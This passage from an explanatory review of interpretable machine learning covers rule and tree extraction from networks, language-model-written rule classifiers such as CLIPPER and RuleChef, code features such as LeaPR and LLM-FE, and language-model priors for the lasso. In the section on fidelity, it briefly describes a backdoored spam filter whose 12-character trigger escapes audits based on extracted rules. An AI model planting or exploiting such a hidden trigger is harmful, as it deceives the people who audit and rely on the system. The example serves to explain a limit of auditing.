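One creature's formula was argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age). The creature goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, but goes down if its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) is larger than all three grass values. The formula matched the network's action on 509 of 512 test inputs. It also shows that the creature ignores the grass below it, which would be hard to see from the network's 300 weights.

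However, the test inputs were random numbers rather than situations from the creatures' lives, so the copy might do better or worse in the simulation. Wang and colleagues had also kept only creatures that made the most energy-efficient choice at least 75% of the time. Creatures that mostly follow a simple strategy are probably easier to describe with a short formula.

### Language models that probe a black box

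In all of these methods, people designed the procedure that chooses the queries. A language model can also choose them itself. It tries inputs, looks at the outputs and writes code that would explain them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) distinguishes a model that only sees randomly chosen examples from one that can also choose its own. Choosing examples helps only if the model can find inputs for which its hypotheses predict different outputs.

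*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested this with 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a version of Snake. In each of five rounds, a language model watched the hidden program play 20 games, could write up to five opponents to draw out its behavior, and then submitted its own version of the program. Each submission was scored on how much closer its actions were to the hidden program's than a simple starter program's were. Of twelve models, the best, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance and the weakest closed 34%. With more reasoning effort and a different coding tool, GPT-5.5 left an average distance of 0.08, compared with GPT-5's 0.15.

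Letting the models write opponents reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, but made no difference on average for two weaker models. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls so that games would last longer and show more of the target's behavior, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still. For 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model, the model's final version was worse than an earlier one.

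The hidden programs were at most a few hundred lines long, so a readable program that matches each one perfectly is known to exist, but a network may not have one. In a Stanford course report, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang tried real language-model behavior as well as hidden programs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 96 programs to choose its own tests over up to five turns. On 11 other small programs it hadn't seen, this raised the average share of cases its code got right from 0.28 to 0.61. A smaller model that was given 100 examples instead of choosing its own reached 0.91 after training. The code often had the right structure but the wrong numbers, such as a grade boundary at 90 instead of 93.

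They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy various houses and fitted a program to its answers. The program outputs yes if the house costs less than $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from a school (the unit isn't stated). It agreed with Gemini on 87% of held-out houses. The program may show how Gemini judges houses, but if Gemini rarely answered yes, a program that always outputs no would also score well. The requirement that a house not be too close to a school is also odd. It could be a quirk of Gemini's or an accident of the 100 examples, and the program alone doesn't show which.

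### What high fidelity leaves open

Fidelity is an average over the tested inputs, and extraction tends to keep a network's common faults but lose its rare ones. Suppose an attacker has trained a spam filter to let through any message containing a certain string of 12 random characters. Engineers could extract rules from a million ordinary messages and find that the rules agree perfectly with the filter, because none of the messages contains the string. If they use the rules to audit the filter, they will wrongly conclude that it is safe. If they replace the filter with the rules, they will remove the backdoor without knowing it existed.

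Even on the tested inputs, a small rate of disagreement can matter a lot when an agent acts many times. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the networks of simulated drones that have to find targets together without colliding. Their trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time, up from 78.2% before the researchers designed better features for them. They calculated that the trees had a 0.3% chance of a collision per run. To carry this result over to the networks, they give a worst-case bound:

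network's risk ≤ tree's risk + number of steps × rate of disagreement

A run lasts up to 200 steps, so the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't be more than 1, so this rules out nothing. The bound is so weak because it covers the worst case, in which every disagreement causes a collision. To guarantee that the network's risk was within one percentage point of the tree's, the two would have to agree at least 99.995% of the time.

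The researchers therefore simulated the networks directly and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. But the networks found all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. Farooq and Iqbal explain the difference by where the trees and networks disagreed. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states where another drone was close enough to hit, while 68% were in crowded areas where coordination was hardest. The same 97.9% agreement could have come with a much worse match on collisions if the disagreements had been elsewhere. All runs started with the drones at random positions, so the results don't cover drones that start in a cluster. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each, so a person couldn't easily have found the remaining problems by reading them.

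The extracted copy can also reproduce the network's flaws. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their pole-balancing tree would bring the pole to rest upright, they found that neither the tree nor the network would do so. The reward had only required that the pole not fall too far. They fixed this by extracting a new tree from a conventional controller designed to be stable.

Another remedy is to edit the copy. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a method that extracts a set of logical rules from a trained agent, then tries changes to the rules and keeps those that increase the reward, even when they make the rules less like the agent. This can correct mistakes that reduce the agent's reward. It couldn't have fixed the pole-balancing tree, because that tree already had a perfect score.

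## How do language models write whole classifiers as rules and code?

A language model can write a classifier from labeled examples when there is no network to copy. The simplest approach is to show it examples and ask for a complete program. Kumar and colleagues tried this on seven tabular datasets. With 1,200 training examples, the programs misclassified 24.8% of new cases on average. When the same model wrote one rule at a time, inside a loop run by conventional code, the average error rate fell to 22.4%.

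The comparison somewhat favors the loop, because the model can see only 100 examples at once and the loop shows it a new sample in every round, whereas the complete program comes from a single sample. But other researchers have also found that language models are better at writing small pieces than whole classifiers. Most of the methods below therefore have the model propose rules or features, then use statistics to choose which ones to keep and how to weight them.

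### CLIPPER's loop

Kumar and colleagues adapted their method, CLIPPER, from SLIPPER, a 1999 algorithm that finds each rule by searching through combinations of simple conditions. CLIPPER has a language model write each rule instead and keeps almost everything else. Every training example has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

```
set a default score and the starting weights
repeat for a chosen number of rounds:
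    draw up to 100 examples, favoring those with high weights
    show them to the language model and ask for one rule
    p = total weight of the positive examples the rule matches
    q = total weight of the negative examples the rule matches
    if the rule helps enough:  keep it and reweight the examples it matches
    otherwise:                 adjust the default score and reweight everything
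```

The model sees only the sample, but the loop calculates p and q on all the training data, so a rule that fits the sample by accident gets a low score. The rule's own weight, α, is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is 1/(2n) for n training examples, which prevents division by zero. The loop then multiplies the weight of each matched positive example by e^(−α) and of each matched negative example by e^(α), and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

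Suppose a rule for spam matches spam with a total weight of 0.30 and legitimate messages with a total weight of 0.05. Ignoring ε, α is ½ ln 6, or about 0.90. The update multiplies the weight of the matched spam by 0.41 and that of the matched legitimate messages by 2.45, so each group now totals about 0.12. The other messages keep their combined weight of 0.65. The total is now 0.895, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives each matched group 0.137 and the rest 0.726.

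The rule now matches equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, so it would get a weight of zero if the model proposed it again. The next sample will include more of the spam the rule missed and more of the legitimate mail it wrongly matched.

The loop computes √p − √q, which is 0.32 here, to decide whether a rule helps enough. This measure comes from boosting, the family of methods that includes SLIPPER. The total before rescaling is always 1 − (√p − √q)², and the error rate on the training data cannot exceed the product of these totals over all rounds, so a larger difference lowers that limit further.

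The rule also has to help more than changing the default score would. Spam and legitimate mail start with equal total weights, so at first the default needs no change and any rule with p greater than q passes. After the round above, spam has a total weight of 0.36 and legitimate mail 0.64, so a new rule has to score more than √0.64 − √0.36 = 0.20. A rule with p = 0.10 and q = 0.02 would score only 0.17, so the loop would reject it and lower the default by 0.29 instead, even though the mail the rule gets right has five times the weight of the mail it gets wrong.

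Each message starts with a default score, and matching rules add their weights to it. In the text-message data, 13.4% of messages are spam, so the default score is ½ ln(0.134/0.866), or about −0.93. A single rule with a weight of 0.90 therefore isn't quite enough to flag a message.

In one version of CLIPPER, the model can also test up to six draft rules on the full training data before submitting one. On census data, it had to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It tested "married, with at least a bachelor's degree, working 40 hours a week or more", which gave p = 0.141 and q = 0.021. Adding "aged 30 or over" reduced q to 0.016 without reducing p. The model submitted this longer rule, even though it had also tested "capital gains above $7,000" (p = 0.100, q = 0), which scored higher on the loop's own measure (0.32 compared with 0.25).

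### How accurate are the rules?

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on eight tabular datasets, including one on reoffending drawn from the COMPAS data. When SLIPPER was also limited to 100 examples per rule, CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training sizes. SLIPPER doesn't need that limit, though, and when it could use all the data, it overtook CLIPPER beyond about 500 training examples.

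Adding hints to the prompt worked better than adding examples. The hints were the best single condition on each column, according to SLIPPER's search of all the data. With them, CLIPPER beat unrestricted SLIPPER at every training size except the largest, 2,000 examples. In earlier tests, going from 100 to 400 examples per prompt slightly increased the error, perhaps because language models are bad at counting in long tables.

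| Method | Average error, 250 examples | Average error, 1,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit (rules plus a linear model) | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Boosted stumps (15 one-question trees) | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER without hints | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, all data | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| CORELS (searches for an optimal rule list) | 24.3% | 23.0% |

The first column averages results over eight datasets, and the second over seven because one dataset was too small. CLIPPER beats the other methods that produce only rules, but two older methods that also produce fairly simple models do just as well. For tabular data with plenty of labeled examples, there is little reason yet to prefer a language model on accuracy alone.

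The results were different on five text datasets of messages, comments and reviews, with 750 training examples each. CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best other conventional method, a type of decision tree. The tree is the fairer comparison, because nearly half of the gap to SLIPPER comes from YouTube comments, where SLIPPER did unusually badly. CLIPPER misclassified 19% to 25% of the Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews, while the better of the two conventional methods misclassified 27% to 35%. One of Skalse's commenters thought rules couldn't do well at tasks like judging whether a text is positive or negative. Rules written by a cheap model do this much better than older rules, but they still get about one review in five wrong.

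These datasets have been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff. With 750 examples, CLIPPER still had the lowest error, 6.9% compared with SLIPPER's 8.4%. But its error was 9.0% when they limited it to the kind of rule SLIPPER can produce, which only checks whether certain words occur. With 50 examples, this restricted version had a lower error than SLIPPER (13.6% compared with 17.7%). The model's prior knowledge of which words matter seems to help most when there are too few examples to learn this from.

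CLIPPER did poorly on a task with many categories. Given a patient's notes, it had to pick which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need. With about 3,300 training notes, it was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for SLIPPER and about 2% for guessing.

A rule can also return a value instead of a category. Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER write functions that find values in the notes, such as the patient's age or sodium level. One rule looks for a number followed by "-year-old" and returns it as the age. Another returns "Female" if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". This would give the wrong answer for a man whose notes mention a woman, unless other rules outvoted it. The functions scored 93.7 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of returned values that are correct) and recall (the share of requested values that the rules find). Patterns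 that the researchers wrote with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 95.3.

The rules did worse, at 90.8, when they could only search for text patterns and copy the matches. General Python code can also do calculations. For example, one function read "platelet count of 233 k/μL" and multiplied 233 by 1,000 to convert it to the required unit.

### Revising a whole set of rules

In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model first writes a whole set of rules from a task description and some examples. Software runs the rules, groups their mistakes by type, and shows the model a sample from each group so that it can add, change or delete rules. The software accepts a revision only if F1 on held-out examples doesn't fall or precision improves. When two rules conflict, the one with higher priority applies, and if their priorities are equal, the one with higher precision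 on the held-out examples applies.

That check mattered when Kovács and colleagues had the model write rules to find personal information in court decisions for removal. The first draft scored 74.2 on items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 7.4 on names, places and other items that depend on meaning. Revising the rules without the check raised the score on meaning-dependent items to 38.2 but lowered the score on fixed-format items to 63.2, because the model wrote patterns that fit the mistakes it had just seen. With the check, the rules scored 83.5 on fixed-format items and 44.4 on the others. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about 3 points. Prompting a language model directly still did better than the rules on names and places, but not on dates and numbers.

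People can correct the rules in plain English. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. After a person wrote one sentence telling the model never to match such numbers, the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, which is still poor. The correction took only two calls to the model, and the same two calls also handled comments on two other rules.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER and RuleChef on sorting bank customers' questions into five types, using the same cheap model and the RuleChef team's own script. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef often replaced its first rules with one broad pattern for each type of question, and its final rules matched only about half of the test questions. The researchers gave the rest the most common label.

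This is a harsh test for a system designed to give no answer rather than a wrong one. In RuleChef's own experiment, which used a stronger model, the rules found the right type for 61% of questions, and 97.6% of the answers they gave were correct. Someone could use such rules for the questions they match and send the rest to a language model. If the rules have to handle every question, CLIPPER is much better, although prompting a strong language model directly was about 98% accurate on the same task.

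### What does the language model contribute?

A language model has already learned that a bachelor's degree tends to raise a person's income, whereas SLIPPER has to learn this from the training examples. To measure how much this prior knowledge helps, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless labels such as "a01" and "v2", and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

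Hiding the names raised error by 3.3 points when predicting whether water is safe to drink and by 2.5 when predicting reoffending, but lowered it by 2.2 when predicting whether a student will go to college. Knowledge of the subject seems to help on average but sometimes misleads. Hiding the names also removes any help from having memorized a famous dataset, so the test can't separate that from knowledge about the world.

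Knowledge should matter more when there is hardly any data. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with as few as two examples per class. The language model gets the names and types of the columns but none of the examples. It writes at least ten rules with one condition each, such as "age is at least 20", and rates its confidence in each. A conventional algorithm then builds a small decision tree. At each branch, the algorithm starts with the rules the model was most confident about and picks the one that best separates the labeled examples. Finally, the model reviews each path through the tree and, if it is more than 70% confident, can change that path's prediction.

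With two examples per class, these trees were 75.3% accurate on average over eight datasets. An ordinary tree learner reached 63.7% and logistic regression, a standard linear method, 67.6%. Trees that a model wrote all at once were 62% to 63% accurate. Separate rules were more accurate than complete paths with the same number of conditions, which agrees with CLIPPER's results. The trees' advantage over the ordinary learner and logistic regression shrank as data increased. On one dataset, with 48 examples, logistic regression was slightly ahead (85.5% compared with 84.0%).

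The final review raised accuracy by 8% on one dataset and 2% on another. But it also means that some of the tree's predictions come from the language model rather than from patterns in the data, and a reader can't tell which ones by looking at the tree.

Which language model writes the rules seems to make little difference. Kumar and colleagues tested six models in CLIPPER, and their average errors on seven datasets ranged only from 23.3% to 24.8%. The smallest, Qwen 3.5 9B, did as well as one of the larger ones. The researchers also gave the whole task to coding agents, which could read all 250 training examples and run any code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 26.8% as an agent but 23.4% in CLIPPER, and Haiku 4.5 had 28.1% as an agent and 24.2% in CLIPPER.

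Kumar and colleagues conclude that the loop matters more than the model, which holds for small models. But Sonnet 5 did about equally well as an agent (23.6%) and in CLIPPER (23.3%), and the best agents, Sol and Opus 5, reached about 23%. For strong models, the loop mainly saves money. A CLIPPER run with Flash-Lite cost about 4 cents, while runs with several of the larger agents cost between 39 cents and $1.02.

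Sol's average error was 22.9% when the researchers did not let it use existing learning algorithms. In earlier runs without this restriction, it sometimes fitted a conventional model and copied it out as rules. Its average error in those runs was 20.7%, the lowest of any system in the comparison, so the most accurate rules came partly from ordinary statistical software. But Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did worse than their rivals when they tried the same thing. Agents can also design new learning algorithms. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), they repeatedly rewrote the code that fits a model.

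### Features written as code

A rule like "age is at least 30" needs a meaningful feature, such as age. Chess positions and images don't come with useful features, and a single square or pixel is of little use to a decision tree. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) have a language model write the features as Python functions. Each function takes an input, such as a chess position, and returns a number, such as White's lead in material. Decision trees then combine the features. They call the result a LeaPR model and give two algorithms for finding the features.

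The first, F2, adapts an earlier method called FunSearch. The language model writes ten features at a time. Software then trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by voting or averaging, on all the features so far and calculates how much each one contributes. It shows the model some of the features with their scores and asks for ten more. The software rescores every feature in each round, because keeping the scores from when features were first added would always favor the early features, which were scored when there were few others.

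The second algorithm, D-ID3, grows one decision tree. At each step it finds the endpoint responsible for the most error and prompts the language model for features that might separate the examples there. The prompt describes the answers that lead to that endpoint and, for chess and text, includes some of the examples. In one case these were chess positions in which White was less than 3 points ahead in material and the two sides had similar numbers of pieces. The algorithm then splits the endpoint using the best feature and threshold. This tends to produce more specialized features. One from late in the chess run adds up how close each side's pawns are to promotion, counting only pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

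After running either algorithm, the researchers train a new forest of 500 trees on up to 1,000 features. This is close to Oesterheld's suggestion for chess, but uses trees instead of a network to combine the features. The forest estimates White's chance of winning, and a program can play by choosing the move that leads to the best estimate. Poesia and Sampaio measured how often this move was also the first choice of Stockfish, the strongest publicly available chess engine.

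| Model | Training positions | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 11.4% |
| Forest given only the piece on each square | 200,000 | 14.5% |
| Best LeaPR model | 200,000 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 30.3% |
| Same transformer design | 500 million | 58.5% |

The features more than doubled the forest's score and let it beat a neural network trained on 250 times as much data. But the network kept improving with more data, while the forest gained almost nothing beyond 200,000 positions. One reason may be that, as Poesia and Sampaio point out, each of their features works directly from the input, whereas a network's layers build features out of other features.

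The 33.5% result used features from GPT-5 mini. Features from the older GPT-4o mini reached only 17.2%, even though they predicted Stockfish's evaluations slightly better. Choosing a move means comparing positions that differ by only one move, so a feature that separates winning positions from losing ones may be too crude for this task.

On images, the features added very little. The best LeaPR model recognized 96.9% of handwritten digits, compared with 95.6% for a forest that used the raw pixels and 98.8% for a neural network. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 88.5%, 88.3% and 90.9%. The other three combinations of algorithm and language model did worse than raw pixels on both datasets. The language model had seen only the names of the categories, not the images, so it had to guess what would distinguish the categories. Some guesses were good, such as counting the loose ends of the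 pen strokes to tell a 5 from an 8, since a 5 has two and an 8 has none. The main benefit of such features over raw pixels is that a person can understand them.

The best LeaPR model distinguished AI-written text from human-written text nearly as well as a specialized detector, with an F1 of 98.8 compared with 99.0. One of its most important features, the share of quotation marks that are curly rather than straight, suggests why the task was so easy. Human texts used one kind throughout, whereas AI texts often mixed the two. This difference probably comes more from how people collected and typed the texts than from how AI writes, and anyone could remove it by replacing the quotation marks.

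A LeaPR model trained to tell land birds from water birds had a similar fault. It correctly classified every land bird photographed on land but only 84% of those shown against water. For one that it got wrong, two of the three most influential features measured vegetation in the picture. The model made little use of a feature for the bird's color. The researchers had to find this out with SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, because the model's forest of 500 decision trees is too large to read directly.

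### Screening rules with significance tests

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, ask GPT-5.2 for many rules in one call and then discard the bad ones. The rules predict whether a startup founder will succeed, based on records of their education, jobs and earlier companies. Some earlier systems had a language model apply each rule to each founder. With 30 rules and 4,500 founders, this would require 135,000 judgments, and the answers could change from one run to the next. Mahesh and colleagues instead have GPT-5.2 write each rule as a line of Python, which takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same answer for the same founder.

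The prompt includes 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders and asks for 30 rules, such as "has previously sold a company or taken one public". Each rule then has to pass three tests:

- The founders it matches succeed more often than the 9% average.
- The difference is statistically significant, with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. A rule that matches 100 founders needs about 14 successes among them, when 9 would be average.
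- It matches between 1% and 50% of all founders.

Logistic regression gives each surviving rule a weight. Software then looks for groups of founders that the rules handle badly, and a second call requests 30 more rules aimed at those groups. The method uses one call per round, and the reported results come from two rounds.

After the first round, 30.6% of the founders that the model picked were successful, and it found 21.0% of all the successful ones. After the second, the figures were 37.5% and 16.3%. GPT-4o, when asked about each founder directly, had 30.0% and 16.3%. Mahesh and colleagues also report F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more importance to precision:

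F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The reported F0.5 scores are 27.7% for the first round, 25.0% for the second and 25.7% for GPT-4o. By this measure, the second round made the model worse, and slightly worse than GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as better. But the second-round figures are inconsistent, because a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% give an F0.5 of about 29.8%. Averaging over several test groups might explain some of the difference, but otherwise at least one of the figures is wrong.

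The results are probably also too optimistic. The researchers tested the rules on all 4,500 founders before splitting the founders into training and test groups to evaluate the logistic regression, so they had already used the founders in each test group to choose the rules. Chance alone can't explain the results, since only about 3 of the 60 rules would pass the significance test if all of them were useless, and 40 passed. But chance could easily exaggerate the strongest results.

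The rule with the highest success rate, 6.5 times the average, picks out founders of security companies who have held technical security jobs. It matches 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, of whom about 10 succeeded. The researchers required a rule to match at least 1% of founders, so they should have discarded this one and three of the next four. An investor who read the rule would probably find it sensible, but couldn't tell from the code how few people it was based on.

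## What can a language model add to a small statistical model?

A small dataset often can't show which features matter. If doctors measure the activity of 1,592 genes in only 130 tumors, many different sets of genes will appear to predict the type of tumor, mostly by luck. A language model has been trained on a lot of medical text about these genes, and it can use that knowledge to score phrases, create new features, rank features or make first guesses at coefficients. It doesn't have to write the classifier, because conventional software can fit everything else to the data.

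### Scores for phrases

The phrase dictionary of Singh and colleagues classifies a text by adding up the scores of the phrases in it. These scores are hard to estimate. One dataset, with 2,313 training sentences of financial news, contains 39,597 distinct three-word phrases, and 91% of them occur only once in training. If "profit fell sharply" occurs once, in a negative sentence, we can't tell from the data whether that phrase or something else made the sentence negative.

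Aug-GAM, the method that builds the dictionary, has far fewer numbers to learn. It passes each phrase separately through BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which converts the phrase to an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Aug-GAM then learns one weight for each position in the list:

score(phrase) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

The e's are the numbers in the phrase's embedding and the w's are the weights. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A phrase with the embedding (0.5, 0.2) would score 0.8, and one with (−0.4, 0.3) would score −1.1. All phrases share the same weights, so the method can score a rare phrase using what it learned from common phrases with similar meanings.

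The embeddings and weights don't change after training, so each phrase has one fixed score. Developers can compute the scores once, save them in the dictionary and discard BERT. This works only because BERT processes each phrase alone. If it processed whole sentences, the embedding of "fell sharply" would depend on the words around it. However, the model ignores everything about a text except which phrases it contains. Phrases that weren't in the training text have no entry, so the program must either skip them or use BERT again to score them.

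| Dataset | Best other readable model | Aug-GAM | BERT on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 86.4% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Movie reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Movie reviews (SST2) | 83.4% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

On the first three datasets, Aug-GAM closed a third to just over half of the accuracy gap between the other readable models and BERT. It barely helped on tweets. Singh and colleagues also trained BERT further on each dataset, so some of the improvement comes from the labels rather than from general knowledge of language. A reader can't see why a phrase gets a high score from BERT's embedding, but can see the score and change it if it looks wrong.

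Aug-Tree, from the same paper, adds phrases to a decision tree. A conventional algorithm first finds the phrase that best separates the examples, such as "not good". GPT-3 then suggests 100 similar phrases, and software drops any that make the separation worse. The tree might then use a text search to check whether the text contains "bad", "poor" or "dull". But a phrase that never occurs in the training texts can't make the separation worse, so it stays in the tree without evidence for it. This helps the tree handle new words if GPT-3's suggestions are good. The augmented trees did better than ordinary ones, but worse than the additive models.

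### New features

The most useful quantity in a table may be a combination of columns. One standard dataset describes balance scales by the weight on each side and its distance from the pivot. The scale tips toward the side where weight times distance is larger. A decision tree needs many questions to approximate that product, but a programmer or a language model can write it in one line of code.

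FeatLLM, a system from 2024, had language models write yes-or-no features for tables. Kumar and colleagues report that in most of its experiments it wrote 200 rules per class from at most 64 labeled examples, and a conventional method then learned how to combine them. It didn't use the results to write better rules. Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy (2025), in *LLM-FE*, added that step:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
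    give the language model the task, the column names,
        a few rows and some of the best programs so far
    have it write three programs that compute new features
    for each program:
        add its features to the table and train a predictor
        score the predictor on held-out rows
        save the program with its score
return the program with the best score
```

The saved programs are kept in three separate groups, and each prompt draws on only one, so that a single early success doesn't shape every later program.

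With GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the features, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 99.0% on the balance scales and from 86.9% to 96.9% on positions from a board game called jungle chess. It rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on the other 17 classification datasets, and the median gain over all 19 was half a point. New features seem to help a lot when the table lacks a simple but important combination of its columns, and very little otherwise. In the same comparison, FeatLLM usually did worse than the original columns and reached only 57.7% on jungle chess, although it was designed for much smaller datasets.

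A useless feature does little damage in LLM-FE because it lowers the score on held-out rows, which makes the loop favor another program. Average accuracy was at least as high as with the original columns alone on all 19 datasets. The features are ordinary code, unlike features that a language model must evaluate at run time. But the predictor was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so a person could read the features and still not be able to follow a prediction. LLM-FE also prompts the language model for complex features, because language models otherwise tend to write simple ones. This may improve accuracy, but it makes the features harder to read.

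### Which features to keep

The tumor data already has too many features. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2025) had language models choose features from their names alone, for example by rating how important "blood pressure" is for predicting "heart failure". It reports that GPT-4's choices were competitive with those of the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, even though GPT-4 never saw the training data.

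However, nothing in this procedure catches a bad rating. In *LLM-Lasso*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025) replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes in a lymphoma dataset with random strings. GPT-4o made up reasons for its ratings of these nonexistent genes, and selecting features by its ratings worked worse than selecting them at random.

LLM-Lasso uses the ratings only to adjust the lasso, which still has to fit the data. It minimizes

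½ Σ (y − prediction)² + λ Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|

The first sum measures the errors on the training data. The second penalizes each coefficient βⱼ according to its size, where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and wⱼ is the penalty weight for that feature. In the ordinary lasso every wⱼ is 1, but here the language model assigns lower weights to features it rates as important.

The effect is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and standardized (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1). The lasso then moves the estimate it would have made without a penalty toward zero by (λ/n) × wⱼ, where n is the number of examples, stopping if it reaches zero. Suppose λ/n is 0.4 and the unpenalized estimate is 0.5.

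| Penalty weight | Reduction | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 (ordinary lasso) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The same evidence can therefore produce a substantial effect, a small one or none, depending on the advice. Strong evidence can still overcome bad advice, because a feature with weight 2 enters the model if its unpenalized estimate is larger than 0.8.

LLM-Lasso also adjusts how much the advice counts. It raises every weight to a power η, so η = 2 turns weights of 0.5 and 2 into 0.25 and 4, while η = 0 turns all of them into 1 and gives the ordinary lasso. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, picks the η with the lowest error. LLM-Lasso was about as accurate as the ordinary lasso with the scrambled gene names, but with the real names it made fewer errors using fewer genes, especially when the language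 model could look the genes up in a medical database.

### Can bad advice still do harm?

LLM-Lasso can't have a higher cross-validation error than the ordinary lasso, because cross-validation can choose η = 0, which gives the ordinary lasso. Zhang and colleagues say LLM-Lasso is guaranteed never to perform worse, but this doesn't hold on new data, where the chosen η can do worse than η = 0, particularly if it was chosen using few examples.

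Poor importance ratings can make LLM-Lasso less accurate than the ordinary lasso. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) ran simulations with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, and 100 or 250 examples. They generated ratings whose quality ranged from 0.5 (random) to 1 (perfect). When the quality was 0.7 or lower, the error in LLM-Lasso's coefficients was up to 1.64 times the ordinary lasso's. With 100 examples and a quality of 0.7, LLM-Lasso included 35.6% of the irrelevant features with the top rating and none of the relevant features with the lowest rating. Nobody knows the quality of a real language model's ratings in advance, so a user can't tell whether LLM-Lasso will do worse than the ordinary lasso.

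Skinner and colleagues propose using the ratings to set the prior probability that each feature belongs in the model:

θⱼ = s × wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all features)

Here s is the share of features expected to matter and wⱼ is a rating from 1 to 5. If s is 0.1, η is 1 and four features have ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. If η is 0, all four are 0.1 and the ratings have no effect. The method gives η = 0 a prior probability of one half, so the ratings count only if the data support them. In the simulations, random ratings left the error almost unchanged, while ratings with a quality of 0.9 cut it to about a quarter in the harder setting.

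Another test used unpublished records of heart-surgery patients to predict a blood marker of kidney injury from more than 1,000 features. In five groups of 163 to 265 patients, GPT-5.2's ratings reduced the squared error by 5% on average. When GPT-5.2 gave the probabilities directly instead of ratings, the error rose in all five groups, by 5% to 49%. This suggests language models are better at ranking features than at supplying numbers. A second version of the method, built on a different baseline, improved less and did worse than its baseline in one group.

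A later paper, *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), gives a more cautious guarantee. Its system, Statsformer, trains many predictors, some with the language model's advice and some without, and weights them using their held-out predictions. The paper proves that the result is no worse than the best weighted average of those predictors, apart from an error term. That term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the guarantee is weakest for small datasets, where the advice should be most useful.

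To test this, Zhang and colleagues inverted the ratings so that the least relevant features came first. Statsformer then did about as well as with no ratings. With genuine ratings from OpenAI's o3, its error fell by 26% on a leukemia dataset of 189 patients and by less than 5% on each of seven other datasets. But the finished predictor combines random forests, boosted trees and other models, so it is no longer readable the way a lasso model is.

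### Which features to combine

A generalized additive model with one curve per feature can't express that links are suspicious only when the sender is new. It would need an interaction term, which depends on both features together. Nine features have 36 possible pairs and 84 possible triples, and a model with a term for each would be hard to read.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to choose the interactions. TabPFN is a large network, trained on synthetic tables, that predicts labels for new rows of a table from labeled ones. It isn't a language model and has no information about what words like "sender" mean, but it is very good at finding patterns in small tables. For each row, the method hides various sets of features, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and identifies which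 pairs or triples of features have a joint effect. It then adds the combinations it finds in the most rows to the additive model.

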